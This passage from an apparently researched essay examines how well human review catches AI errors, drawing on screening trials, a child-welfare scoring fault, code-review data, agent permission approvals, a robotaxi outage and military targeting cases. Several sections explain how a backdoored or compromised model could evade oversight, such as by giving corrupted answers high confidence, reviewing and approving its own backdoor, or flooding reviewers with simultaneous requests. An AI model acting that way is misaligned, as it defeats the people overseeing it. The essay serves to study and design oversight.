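Some experiments have tested training directly against manipulation, with weaker results. The lesson on altered mammograms barely raised the average catch rate. The people who looked for backdoored classifiers all had the same practice, but only those with the best tool did well, so practice may help little if reviewers have no way to test a suspicion.

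### Choosing which cases people see

The remedies described so far take up more of people's time. Learning to defer is meant to save time by sending people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The system uses past cases to estimate how likely the model and a person are each to be right. It defers when the person's chance is higher by enough to justify a review.

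In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening with over 80,000 women in Sweden, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, then sent those with high scores to two radiologists and the rest to one. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that this cut reading work by 44.3%. The radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

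Learning to defer works less well when the system cannot identify where people would do better. Xu and colleagues tried several rules based on the confidence of the model and the human participants. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in their study.

An attacker can defeat such a rule by making the model assign high confidence to its corrupted answers. If the depot sent only uncertain classifications to an inspector, the inspector would not see the six worn bearings if the model had classified them with 99% confidence. A tampered screening model could give a tumour a low risk score, and one radiologist would read the image instead of two. The MASAI results come from ordinary screening, so they do not show how the system would perform under attack.

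A review process is safer if the model can add human checks but not remove them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send an image to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A compromised model in that role could waste the radiologists' time or fail to help, but it could not remove either reading. However, using the AI this way saves no reading time.

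Organisations that need the saving from reviewing only some cases can choose them partly by factors the model does not control, such as how serious a mistake would be, a random draw or disagreement with a model from another supplier. Xu and colleagues also found that people were better at recognising everyday fraud and social manipulation, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats, so the type of case may be a better basis than confidence for choosing what people review. The depot could send every bearing with an unfamiliar batch code to an inspector. Under that rule, an inspector would have seen all six worn bearings. An attacker could respond by choosing a common code as the trigger, but the acceptance tests would then be more likely to expose the backdoor.

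## What reviewers do in deployed systems

Researchers can rarely count the errors that people miss in their normal work because, unlike in an experiment with planted errors, they don't know how many there were. After an accident in Pennsylvania, researchers could almost make that count.

### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, according to how likely a child is to be removed from the home or reported again. Workers could disagree with most scores. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

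Because of a fault, some of the tool's database queries returned zero when the family did have a record, so the tool calculated the score without that part of the family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores that hotline workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to create a natural experiment. The fault had accidentally given workers false scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose.

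Workers responded well when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have been labeled "mandatory" whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. These decisions seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated families in the 11 to 15 range whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

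The results for scores that were too high are much weaker. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled "mandatory", but they also declined 34% of all reports with that label. They seem to have been willing to overrule the tool in general, and only slightly more willing when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable sign that workers discounted inflated scores below the highest range.

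Workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but the share they investigated among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

The reviewers could resist the low scores because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the history that the tool was reading as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An attacker who altered the records as well as the score would have deprived them of that history, but they would still have known what the caller said. The person who approves the helicopter depot's new inspection schedule has none of these advantages.

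It is less clear whether the workers recognised any errors. They may have formed their own view from the call and the records and given the score little weight. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only a prediction. The workers do not seem to have realised that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Correcting cases one at a time can prevent a lot of harm, but the fault continues to produce bad scores until someone traces it.

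### Losing the skill to check

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool arrived would have done as well, since they would never have worked without a score. Experienced staff may also get worse at judging for themselves if they stop practising.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma in procedures done without the AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

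According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 40% to about 32%, the earlier cascade with m = 1.5 would grow instead of shrinking.

That comparison is only an illustration, and the study cannot establish that the AI caused the decline. It had no control group, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real change could be small. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

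The doctors in the study worked alone rather than checking an AI's output, and the study did not involve a faulty or compromised system. The study still matters here because several safeguards assume that people can judge without help. Asking reviewers to answer before seeing the model's answer achieves little if they can no longer answer well. Skill loss would also make it harder to switch off a compromised model, because the people taking over would be out of practice.

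### More code than people can read

Software companies keep detailed records of review, so they are a good place to see what happens when machines produce work faster than people can check it. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is merged into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers reached roughly that level after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

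| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The reviewed share r in the earlier formula for what gets past reviewers fell, and the catch rate d may well have fallen too.

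Careful review also remained slower than before the surge, when 90% of pull requests that got a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review, some of them through automatic approval.

Despite this, the usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

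He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers examine the code carefully. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will produce a high merge rate. Reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and they become a smaller share of the total as the volume of new work grows. The insecure code in Oh and colleagues' experiment functioned correctly, so a company that merged it would have had no reason to revert it.

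The flat rates have several possible explanations. The old human reviews may have caught few serious defects, so losing some of them did little harm. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or defects may be piling up that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues had no data on security flaws or outages that could show which is right. In an attack, the second explanation is reassuring only if the AI reviewer is independent of the AI author, because a single compromised model that writes and reviews the code could approve its own backdoor.

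Reviewers at this company checked AI-written code at least as closely as human-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Scrutiny fell for both kinds of code because there was much more to review.

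Review is more uneven in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed fell below 30%. It was already low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests.

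*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. More than two-thirds of them came from people who did not own the code they were changing. The ones from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' work usually gets more scrutiny. The lighter scrutiny would help an outsider trying to slip a backdoor into a project.

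When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company. None of these studies had data on which pull requests contained serious errors, so none can show what share of them reviewers caught.

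### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent carries out a programming task by itself, running commands and editing files. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. This puts a human in the loop in the strictest sense, and it requires the user to make a very large number of decisions.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans it sometimes submits before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in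 showing that people approve them without scrutiny.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve. If an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the commands are dangerous, a user who approves 97% of them rejects 30, which may include all five dangerous commands or none. The rate does show how little practice people get at refusing, which is the condition under which Wolfe and colleagues' participants began to miss their targets.

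The difference between plans and commands is more informative. Users see plans less often than commands, and a plan describes the work in terms they care about, while a single command may mean little out of context. This suggests asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. But users probably reject plans mostly because they want something done differently. A compromised model could also submit a sensible plan and put the harmful step in one of the commands that carry it out.

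Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to supervising them. In an earlier Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns when they were new and about 9% once they had experience. (A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.) The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share also grew with experience. So people checked fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often. Anthropic points out that the default settings require approval for every action, so some of the change may just be users setting up the product as they prefer.

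Independent data on real Claude Code sessions give similar figures. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and about as often when the agent was writing all the code.

These users are active, but they can only object to what they see, and most of their objections presumably concern work that came out wrong. They would have had little to object to in Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents, which did their jobs while leaking data.

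### When every machine asks at once

Sending only a machine's low-confidence cases to human reviewers works as long as those cases don't all arise at once across many machines. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city, where Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can usually cross without help, but sometimes a car first sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo calls these people "fleet response" agents, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that they respond to requests from the software when it encounters an unfamiliar situation. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than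 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, but that the requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

The city's account is harsher. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, in which the county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarises a hearing held the following March, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters on two calls, including one to the substation fire.

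Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, but at any plausible ratio, many simultaneous requests would cause long waits. If 50 operators each needed a minute per request and 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last car would wait half an hour. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an operator might have to move one car before another could go. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to clearing such blockages.

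No attacker was involved, and the cars' driving decisions do not seem to have been wrong. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The failure was in the human confirmations, which Waymo had introduced during its early deployment and which had worked in smaller power cuts. A car that waits in a traffic lane for a person to respond during an emergency causes harm, even though stopping was meant to be the cautious choice.

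Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue of requests for human help, because people will make fewer of the decisions. The change is reasonable when the cars are genuinely uncertain, but it would leave less human review in place if someone tampered with the software. An attacker could also make many machines ask for help at once, so that reviewers answer the important request late or in a hurry.

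### What incident reports leave out

Collections of incident reports cover far more organisations than any single study. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, dated 2015 to 2025, for cases where people had relied on an AI system without checking it properly. They gave each report's title and description to three language models with identical instructions, and counted a report only if all three classified it as involving overreliance. 147 reports, or 11%, met this criterion.

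One of the researchers then classified 100 of the reports without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 78. Judging from the published figures, the researcher saw no overreliance in about 30% of the reports the models had counted, but did see it in about 17% of those they had left out. If both shares held for the whole collection, the true total would be about 310, more than twice the published count. This estimate is shaky because the paper describes a sample with 50 reports from each group, but according to its results table, the models counted only 37 of the 100. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends.

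Even with better labels, the database would not show what share of AI errors reviewers catch. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose for 100 patients and pharmacists stop 95 of the prescriptions. The five that get through may injure someone and end up in the database, while the other 95 harm nobody and probably go unnoticed outside the hospital. The database would then show five failures of human review and no successes. It would show the same if the system had made only five errors and the pharmacists had caught none. Counts of overreliance can therefore rise because more people use AI, even if reviewers are getting better.

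The models' instructions also excluded malicious use such as scams and fraud, so the 147 reports mostly concern accidents. An operator who approved a poisoned model's output would fit the definition of overreliance, but the case would appear in the database only if someone had worked out what happened and reported it. The database lacks both successful attacks that nobody has noticed and errors that reviewers caught, because neither gave anyone an incident to report.

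## Military cases and the cost of slowing down

Inquiries and press investigations describe single failures in more detail than an incident database does, including what the reviewers saw and how long they had to decide. Four military cases from 2003 to 2026 are especially useful because they show how people treat a bad machine output when waiting is risky. Nobody has shown that any of them involved a compromised model, and the errors that investigators and reporters describe were accidents.

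### How much time there is

Delay was one part of the cost c in the earlier condition for when a check is worthwhile, but in war it can be nearly all of it. If a crew is still checking the radar track when a ballistic missile lands, the result is as bad as having no defence. An ammunition depot will still be there the next day, so taking another day to check a planned strike on it does little harm unless the strike depends on surprise.

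The table gives rough times for three kinds of decision and what each form of oversight can do at that pace.

| Decision | Time available | Approving each decision | Watching the system | Preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | A crew can refuse to fire but can rarely look for other evidence | May prevent a second wrong launch, seldom the first | Can forbid firing at objects on certain courses, but a badly chosen limit lets a missile through |
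| Target selection | Minutes to days | An analyst can compare the target with recent images | Can reveal an unusual number or type of targets | Can block targets with old intelligence |
| Intelligence analysis | Hours to weeks | A reader can trace a claim to its original source | Can reveal a source that is often wrong | Can hold back a report that has only one source |

Analysts may spend less time on each review when there are many targets. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If a careful review of one target took an analyst four hours, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. At five minutes per target, it would take ten or eleven shifts.

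But planners can choose fixed targets long before a war. Twenty-five analysts could do the 500 shifts in 20 working days without delaying the first strike. Once the fighting has started, the same standard is much harder to keep. The remaining 12,000 targets came at an average of about 410 a day, and reviewing them would have taken just over 200 analysts working every day. Some of those targets would have moved before the review was finished.

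### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire on a crew's command or by itself. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the other traffic in the area.

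The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A short delay would therefore probably have saved two lives. The crew could not have known that, and against a real missile the same delay might have killed them.

These soldiers were in the loop, but the two signals they had before they fired came from machines and were misleading. A call to a headquarters that knew the Tornado's route would have given them independent information.

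On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to make the launchers ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. By this account, the people involved thought the system would wait for their approval before firing, when in fact it would fire unless they intervened.

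The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier will endanger friendly pilots. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

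Nobody had tampered with either battery, but an attacker who altered the classification rules could make the same symbol appear on a crew's screen. The losses also qualify Kahn's view that armed forces can manage AI's risks through training, because the US Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and the military has not publicly confirmed it.

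Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, gives a detailed summary of the CNN report. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. Before circulating this conclusion, the analyst used AI again, this time to put it in the standard format for intelligence reports. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

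According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the intelligence more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin, and then called off the operation.

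The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Anyone who reads an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot, but in the standard format the same claim looked like the reports that officers rely on every day. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

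The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about human review, because one person passed the error on and others caught it. It would be stronger evidence for review if the officials had followed a routine that required them to trace the claim. Keating points out that the CNN report does not explain how the error came to light. If someone just happened to ask a good question, a similar error might get through next time. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, but there is no count of the errors that people caught.

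Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to checking the report. Preparing to board a ship takes much longer than looking up its manifest, and a few hours' delay would have done little harm unless the ship was about to escape. The possible harm from a false report was enormous, since one source said the report "almost started a war". A check before the report went out would also have been less disruptive than one after the aircraft had taken off.

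People acted on the report at every step, so this was not a cascade in the strict sense. An attacker could start the same chain by poisoning the chatbot or planting false claims in the public sources it reads. Checking the manifest would still expose the error, unless the attacker had altered the manifest too.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said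 the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. By 2018 the school had painted walls and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database.

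Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners. The site became a recommended target for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not establish that a machine decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike.

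Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally examine a target before a strike. If they all worked from the same outdated classification, each additional review added little protection. The officials also told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. When no flag appeared, they may have taken that as confirmation, which would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

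Speed also mattered. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The White House had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the list. But the building was a fixed site, and its playground had been visible from space for eight years. The hurry in February may explain why nobody looked again, but it cannot explain why the analyst's note from 2019 never reached the people who needed it.

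The Pentagon had also cut back a slower check, the teams that map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike. It had built up these teams under the previous administration, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts. A review would at least have involved people whose job was to look for evidence outside the target's file.

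After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already found some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the command now uses new public data on where civilians are, and that some officials and experts privately consider another such strike likely.

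The new function suits the error at Minab, where the evidence existed but nobody had connected it to the target, and it should take little time. Its value against a compromised model depends on how independent it is of that model. If the same software proposes a target and checks it, it could approve its own corrupted decision. There are no published figures for the function's catch rate or false-alarm rate.

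A simpler safeguard would have been a preset limit, such as blocking Maven from recommending any building that nobody had re-examined in the past two years. If the officials' account is right, that rule would have kept Maven from recommending the school, without anyone having to suspect a mistake. An attacker could evade the rule by changing the date in the record, so the dates would need to come from a source the attacker could not edit.

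*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, criticizes the lack of another limit, a rule that would require the Pentagon, after it causes grave civilian harm, to pause, permit an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Such a pause could not have saved the children in Minab, but it could have given investigators time to look for other sites with the same fault in their records before the next strikes. The military disadvantage would depend on how much of the campaign the pause stopped, and commanders could limit that by suspending only strikes on targets with old classifications.

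### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that an AI system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. At its peak early in the war, the system had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

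According to the officers, a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 names in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong if the 90% figure held.

The reported check would catch hardly any of those 18. It would reject a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it would catch none of the wrongly marked men. The errors the officers described included men who had the same name as a militant and people who had a phone that once belonged to one. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had also looked at different evidence.

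The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal and military criteria. The two accounts conflict on what the analysts did before they approved a name, which is the point that matters for human review.

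If the officers are right, commanders knew of an error rate of around 10% and accepted it, along with a form of review that could not reduce it much, so the main failure was not one of detection. These errors did not require an outsider to compromise anything. But a 20-second check would barely hinder an attacker who could add names to such a list.

### Late approval or control in advance

People with military experience draw opposite conclusions from failures like these. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that a person must decide before a weapon kills in close ground combat. His evidence includes a mistake he made in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location,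 and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos thinks software that could flag contradictions between those reports might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the decision, not make it. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge intent from the setting and from how people behave, while software only compares the scene with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean or structured airspace.

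His story fits poorly with his conclusion, because a skilled and careful person approved the wrong action when every source agreed. The Patriot losses also suggest that airspace can be more complicated than it looks. However, another reason to have a person decide, besides catching errors, is that a person can take responsibility, which software cannot. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

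Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, opposes late approval in an essay for the Modern War Institute, the West Point research centre that also published Ramos. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Whenever they see one, they risk either attacking civilians or letting an attacker through. No one can remove both risks, and reducing one usually increases the other. Santoro argues that commanders should decide in advance how to balance these risks, according to doctrine and law, instead of leaving the decision to the frightened soldier who sees the van.

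The usual objection is that combat is too varied for rules written beforehand. Santoro replies that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on large amounts of data, a tired person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. If cues such as how a van moves are regular enough to guide soldiers, engineers can in principle build them into the model. He would still have people watch the system while it operates and step in if its pattern of decisions changes, without second-guessing each decision.

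Santoro's argument is strongest where the approver has no information that the system lacks. The Patriot crew were close to that position. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom Keating cites as the model of a human in the loop, knew something about nuclear strategy that the computer did not take into account. When a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch in 1983, he decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only a few missiles. The Allegheny hotline workers had a similar advantage. Alhajjar's claim that people can recognise an attack is most plausible where they have evidence that the attacker has not tampered with.

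Tampering creates a problem for Santoro's argument too. He writes about errors that good design can reduce, but a backdoor changes the model's behaviour without changing the design that commanders approved. Testing and monitoring may both miss a backdoor that affects only one target in thousands. Control in advance is more reliable when it is outside the model. For instance, a separate program that blocks strikes near known schools will work even if the model proposing the strikes is compromised.

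An unsigned opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that there is little point in using AI to generate a target list if a human reviewer has to repeat the whole analysis, but also little point in having a reviewer who only glances at the list. A quick look cannot confirm the AI's reasoning, though it can still catch absurd mistakes that a person would not make. The article considers this valuable but expects such mistakes to become rarer.

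The larger risk, according to the article, is that an opponent who removes the human step will act faster. The article's best example comes from cyber defence. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by security researchers, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that used it fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who waits two days for someone to approve each repair would now often be too late.

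On this view, the worst arrangement is a reviewer who approves everything, which adds delay without adding safety. The Cipher Brief gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government systems and had less technically skilled Americans enter the changes for them, as ProPublica reported in 2025. The Americans often did not understand what they were approving. The Cipher Brief article suggests either slowing the system enough for real review, or admitting that it runs by itself and designing the safeguards accordingly. It would treat a reversible repair very differently from a lethal strike.

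Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US government's Digital Service, reaches a similar conclusion in Military Times, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. They pressed the same key when the software really failed, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. These were accidents, but the same habit would help an attacker just as much.

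The argument from speed is incomplete, however, because an opponent who skips review will also act on corrupted decisions, and so may only make its mistakes sooner. A faster campaign also does not necessarily win. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months and more than 13,000 targets after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. That does not prove that slower targeting would have gone better, but it weakens the assumption that every hour of review loses something important.

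Annett and Giordano propose varying the amount of oversight with the mission. In the second part of their essay, they recommend mandatory human checkpoints whenever a decision would escalate a conflict, more autonomy where time is short, and logs that investigators can audit. Such a checkpoint would have applied to the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. Their proposal is hardest to apply in missile defence, where a decision can be both urgent and likely to escalate the conflict.

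### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. As Santoro explains, it requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each use of force. It also does not specify when people should exercise that judgment. Santoro thinks that in practice the directive has encouraged the armed forces to rely on last-moment approval.

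The January 2023 version also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships, because attacks may be too fast or too numerous for a person to decide on each response. Its definition of a failure includes cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration, so designers have to consider compromised weapons as well as faulty ones.

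The directive covers weapons, not chatbots that read cargo manifests or programs that write intelligence reports. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it, according to Ynetnews. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

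Meanwhile, the armed forces are using more AI. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to make it available to about three million military and civilian staff. In March the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, a status that Hudson says is meant to secure its funding. Around the start of October, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

International rules are less developed. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule.

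The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement keeps a person in charge of the final decision but does not cover the analysis behind it, which was the gap Danks worried about. The officers who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship also had full authority, but they acted on a false report.

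## Industrial, financial and software cases and the cost of slowing down

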